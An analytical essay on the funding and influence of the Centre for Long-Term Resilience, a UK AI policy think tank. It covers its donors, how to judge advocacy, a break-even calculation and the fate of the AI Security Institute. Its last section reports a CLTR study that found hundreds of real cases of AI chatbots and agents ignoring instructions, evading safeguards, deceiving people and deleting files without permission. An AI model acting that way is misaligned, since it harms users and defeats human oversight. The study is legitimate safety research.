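Donors had given CLTR roughly $4 million by about the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. That was probably a good bet, mainly because it was cheap. CLTR probably did not cause the 2023 turn, but it did not have to for the money to be well spent. Britain still has no binding rules for AI companies, and the bet looks worse if the institutions of 2023 made it easier to put those rules off.

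### Who paid, and why

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave CLTR $100,000 in April 2021, two months before *Future Proof* came out. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Michelle Hutchinson wrote that CLTR had built good contacts with researchers and policymakers and was starting to see concrete results. She worried most that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policies for CLTR to promote. She called the grant preliminary and planned a fuller investigation before the fund gave more.

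*Future Proof* soon answered that worry. Some people in the movement also questioned whether the grant fitted the fund's purpose. In the discussion of the *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), someone from the fund defended the grant as a way to make policymakers more likely to "use EA principles when making decisions". That aim differs somewhat from protecting Britain from disasters, and it would have interested the journalists who wrote about effective altruism's influence in 2023.

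The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, took a much larger risk. It gave CLTR $1,013,000 in the first half of 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited* (2026), when the two founders were still the only staff. By June 2022 it had given over $2.8 million in three rounds, according to CLTR's EA Forum page.

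The fund's method suited an unproven group. In the second round of 2021, six assessors each estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and three funders then set the amounts through discussion and computer simulations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), this favoured projects that at least one assessor was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on. A large grant therefore shows that at least one assessor was very keen on CLTR, but the others may have had doubts.

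The largest known grant came only after the 2023 turn. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records an August 2024 recommendation of £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years, plus a promise to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, the total would be £10 million, including the money it raised. By then CLTR had a public record and the government took its subject seriously, so this grant was much safer than the early ones.

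| Date | Donor | Sum | Stated reason, or the donor's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to June 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $2.8 million | General support, at least for the first grant |
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | Good contacts and early signs of results |
| By about the end of 2022 | A private foundation | Over £1 million | Mainly impact investing and help for poorer countries |
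| By about the end of 2022 | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | Global dangers, including advanced AI and synthetic biology |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million, plus up to £3 million in matching | Fits its AI and biosecurity programmes |
| Undated | Founders Pledge | Undisclosed | Direct advice to officials and research they can use |

### What donors could know

A donor in spring 2021 could see two founders who knew how Whitehall worked, a board with some expertise in AI and biology, and a government that was writing three relevant strategies. But CLTR did not yet employ an AI specialist, and nobody could have known that a chatbot would make AI a matter for the Prime Minister within two years. Donors were then funding work on pandemics and risk management at least as much as work on AI, so they were partly lucky that AI became the urgent subject.

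Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CLTR in August 2023, between the summit's announcement and the summit itself. Much of its argument was about Britain, which had the world's sixth-largest economy, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and offices of the leading AI companies, so other governments might copy its policies. Founders Pledge also thought that CLTR had a "proven track record", citing its contributions to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the Biological Security Strategy and the NSRA's longer horizon.

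The Taskforce and the summit are missing from that list. Founders Pledge mentioned the summit only as a sign of Britain's importance, although it was trying to persuade people to give and had good reason to credit CLTR if it could. The three changes it listed are real but modest, and it did not estimate how likely each would have been without CLTR. Founders Pledge was also assessing a group it backed, since its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes CLTR.

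A year later, Founders Pledge recommended CLTR again. Its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* described governments as "under-resourced, ill-equipped and vulnerable to regulatory capture". Tom Barnes, who wrote the research, had just been on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert, which left him thinking that governments were unprepared. Founders Pledge saw this as a reason to give more, but a sceptical donor might have concluded that the earlier advocacy had not worked very well. A donor needs some other way to judge the work if both success and failure justify another grant.

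### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explain why a donor can't measure advocacy the way a charity can count the breakfasts it serves. Years may pass with no change before a lot changes at once, and every group working on the issue will then say it was decisive.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Supporters of each worked for more than a decade, spent heavily, won over some large businesses and had a policy ready. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A donor who studied only the health campaign would have concluded that its tactics were excellent,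 even though the climate campaign had used most of them and failed.

CLTR is a bit like the health campaign, in that people are interested in its early work because the government later acted. Teles has since become blunter about this. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the British consultancy Firetail, he compared advocacy to playing Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. An advocate needs a bullet loaded when the moment comes, but the timing is mostly chance. He added that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

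Teles and Schmitt advise donors to fund many groups and judge them as a whole after a long time. They also think donors should evaluate organisations rather than campaigns. A good group can adapt its plans when circumstances change, has credibility with officials, and trains people who go on to do useful work elsewhere, even though losing them hurts the group.

CLTR does fairly well by these standards. It proposed no rules for AI developers in 2021 but had a detailed plan for regulating them in 2023, which is the kind of adaptability Teles and Schmitt recommend. Leung left its board and later helped run the state's testing institute. But the most useful evidence is a group's reputation among people in its field, and Teles and Schmitt warn that friends judge each other too generously. Many of CLTR's donors, co-authors and admirers came from the same few organisations. A careful evaluator would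 want to hear from officials who had worked with CLTR and were not impressed, but nobody has published their views.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply to the essay, offers donors a more systematic way to compare grants. Its framework of nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing, is meant to support expert judgement. In mid-2021 CLTR would have scored well on champions, since politicians from three parties had endorsed *Future Proof*, and on timing for biosecurity. The timing for AI would have looked fairly ordinary. The framework could have helped a donor choose between CLTR and another think tank, but not predict ChatGPT.

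### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can still show how much CLTR needed to achieve. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose donors spent $3 million, which is about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave by June 2022. Suppose also that there was a 20% chance of a policy window opening while CLTR was at work, and a 10% chance that CLTR would change the outcome if one did. The chance of both was 2%:

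0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

To break even, the change has to be worth enough that 2% of its value equals the money spent:

$3 million ÷ 0.02 = $150 million

This assumes that any change CLTR brought about would be good. Advocates can also make policy worse, for example by persuading a government to adopt a useless safeguard instead of a useful one. If 30% of the possible changes did as much harm as the other 70% did good, the harm would cancel out much of the benefit:

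0.02 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.008

$3 million ÷ 0.008 = $375 million

If half the changes were harmful, the expected benefit would be zero and no sum would be large enough. A donor who doubts that anyone knows what good AI policy looks like should therefore worry more about the 30% figure than the others.

The $150 million is about £120 million, more than the Taskforce's first budget. Even if CLTR had single-handedly moved that whole budget from a worthless project to one worth exactly what it cost, it would not have earned back its grants. For CLTR to earn them back, the safety work had to be worth more than the government paid for it.

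But $150 million is very little compared with the cost of a disaster. Lowering the chance of another £300 billion pandemic by 0.04 percentage points would be worth £120 million, or about $150 million. Matching the $375 million figure would take a reduction of 0.1 points. Donors did not need to believe in a risk of human extinction, or care about people in the distant future, to consider this a good bet. Still, nobody has shown that the Taskforce or its successor has reduced the risk by even that much.

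Donors in 2021 did not know that a policy window would open, so we cannot judge their choice by replacing the 20% with 100%. That change, which lowers the break-even value to $30 million, is more relevant to whether CLTR made good use of its luck. For that question, the 10% chance of changing the outcome is probably too generous. A 1% chance would raise the break-even value to $300 million.

Donors also want to do better than break even. If spending the same $3 million on methods for testing AI models would have produced $30 million of benefit, CLTR's work would have had to produce as much, and the required value would rise tenfold to $1.5 billion. That was a serious alternative, because the Taskforce relied heavily on testing methods that non-profits and companies had already developed. But the calculation leaves out whatever CLTR achieved without a policy window on AI, including its contribution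 to the Biological Security Strategy, which alone may have been worth the money.

### Fund early or wait?

Advocates of early funding usually argue that trust takes years to build. An official in a crisis will call someone they already know. Some policies may also be politically possible only in a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, suggests this may be true of rapid progress on global AI rules. If so, someone has to prepare while few politicians are interested.

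The argument against paying early is that in 2021 nobody knew what to ask for. Even if ministers had adopted every AI proposal in *Future Proof*, they would still have had no arrangement for testing GPT-4 before its release. By 2023 the authors knew much more about what AI companies were building, and their advice was better.

Waiting also saves money if the policy window never opens. In the example above, the early donor pays $3 million whether or not it opens. A donor who waits pays only once it has opened, so a group funded then with a 2% chance of changing the outcome would be as good value as an early group with a 10% chance. If waiting also made bad advice less likely, an even smaller chance would be enough.

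In 2023, though, a donor who came late might not have had even a 2% chance. Whittlestone started work about three months after CLTR announced her appointment, a normal delay for a senior hire, and ministers made their main decisions that spring over about the same length of time. If a donor had noticed the opportunity in mid-March 2023 and funded a similar post that day, the new hire would probably not have started until after the summit was announced.

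A latecomer could still have worked on what followed the spring decisions, such as guidance for companies, preparations for the summit and proposals for a law. CLTR's most visible work on AI came in that period. Being early was therefore probably a large advantage for the spring decisions, though there is little sign that CLTR used it, and a smaller one for the work CLTR is known to have done.

A donor unsure about policy could fund people and contacts without committing to a particular proposal. General support did roughly that, and it let CLTR change its position on regulating developers without asking anyone's permission. The EA Infrastructure Fund's small first grant, with a review to follow, was also sensible, although $100,000 would not have paid two staff for long.

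### Has the institute lasted?

Teles and Schmitt borrow the idea of "policy durability" from the political scientist Eric Patashnik. Some reforms create supporters who defend them, but small changes undo others over the years, as happened to America's 1986 tax reform.

The AI Security Institute has lasted better than most new government units. Labour kept it, and although ministers changed its name and emphasis in 2025, it still tests AI models. In July 2026, days after Andy Burnham became prime minister, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) listed it among the main assets he had inherited. Cavanaugh and Singer reported that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year to look for vulnerabilities. The vague promise of access that Sunak announced in 2023 had led to useful access.

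Cavanaugh and Singer also credit the institute with bringing together over 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 governments. They are less convincing when they say that a British industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems developed around the institute, since businesses have their own reasons to want AI checked. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI at the time, and so belonged to the wider network that had argued for this kind of work.

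Some of the people Sunak's government recruited have stayed too. Henry de Zoete, who led Sunak's work on the summit, is now one of the institute's two directors, and he signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that November. Leung is the institute's vice-chair. Britain would probably have lost more of its institutional memory on AI policy if they had left with that government.

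Ministers also still talk about the risks. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wants Britain to take the lead on them and has told other countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). In October, the government announced protective measures together with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Outside experts are asking for more diplomacy like that at Bletchley Park. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, though it accepts that these would need US and Chinese support.

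The institute is still fragile. Sunak set it up without an Act of Parliament, so a later prime minister could close it without one. It also depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. Anthropic's willingness to share Mythos shows that the institute has earned some trust, but a company that did not trust it could refuse.

### The missing AI bill

Labour seemed ready to change this. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *From Turing to Tomorrow* noted in 2025 that the new government had not yet kept the promise. It was still unmet in August 2026, when the blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged the new prime minister to keep it. Oliritchie argued that the case for such a law in 2024 had relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, and that AI could now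 do those things.

Others have made similar complaints about the pace. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the centre-left think tank IPPR, says AI policy has been too timid. In July the law firm DWF wrote in *AI safety and sovereignty* (2026) that the government had passed a couple of milestones but was still "keeping to the slow lane".

The institute may be part of the reason. Ministers with no law to offer can point to a respected team of scientists who test the most powerful models, and so can the companies, even though the team certifies nothing. Because the institute needs the companies' cooperation, ministers also have a reason not to annoy them with a bill. On this view, the 2023 turn helped the companies deflect pressure and used up political will that might have produced binding rules. For a donor, that would be the 30% in the calculation, a change that looked like success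 but did harm.

There is little sign that Britain used its AI safety institute as an excuse to avoid regulation in 2023, since ministers had decided against new legislation before they turned to safety. France also resisted binding rules that autumn, more than a year before it had its own institute, so a government evidently doesn't need an institute to justify resisting regulation.

The objection is stronger for the years since 2024, because Labour had promised a law and then held back. Early access to models like Mythos has become valuable for national security, and a government might well hesitate to risk losing it. But ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, which would have made them cautious about regulation even without the institute. The institute has probably made delay a little easier without being the main cause of it. If Parliament does pass a law, the government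 will need people who can tell whether a company is obeying it, and the institute already employs some.

### CLTR's recent work

CLTR now collects more evidence about how AI systems behave. For its April 2026 study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), it searched publicly available information for real cases of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Researchers usually study scheming with artificial tests, but a model may do things in a test that it would never do in ordinary use. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), CLTR found nearly 700 cases of chatbots and AI agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people, including some that deleted emails and files without permission.

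The cases show that this happens outside the laboratory but not how often, because people rarely post about an agent that followed its instructions. They are still useful to a government that does not require companies to report such incidents. In August 2023, CLTR helped propose that the government collect reports of AI accidents and misuse, and to some extent CLTR has now started doing so itself.

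The centre has also studied public opinion. IPPR cites CLTR's 2025 work for the finding that AI has risen from tenth in 2022 to third among the global risks people perceive, behind climate change and war.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, paid CLTR for the study of scheming. In its early years, CLTR had used donors' money to advise officials for free. The institute's funding gives CLTR some reason to be polite about it, but the study found hundreds of examples of AI systems misbehaving, which is awkward for a government that has put off regulating the companies that make them.
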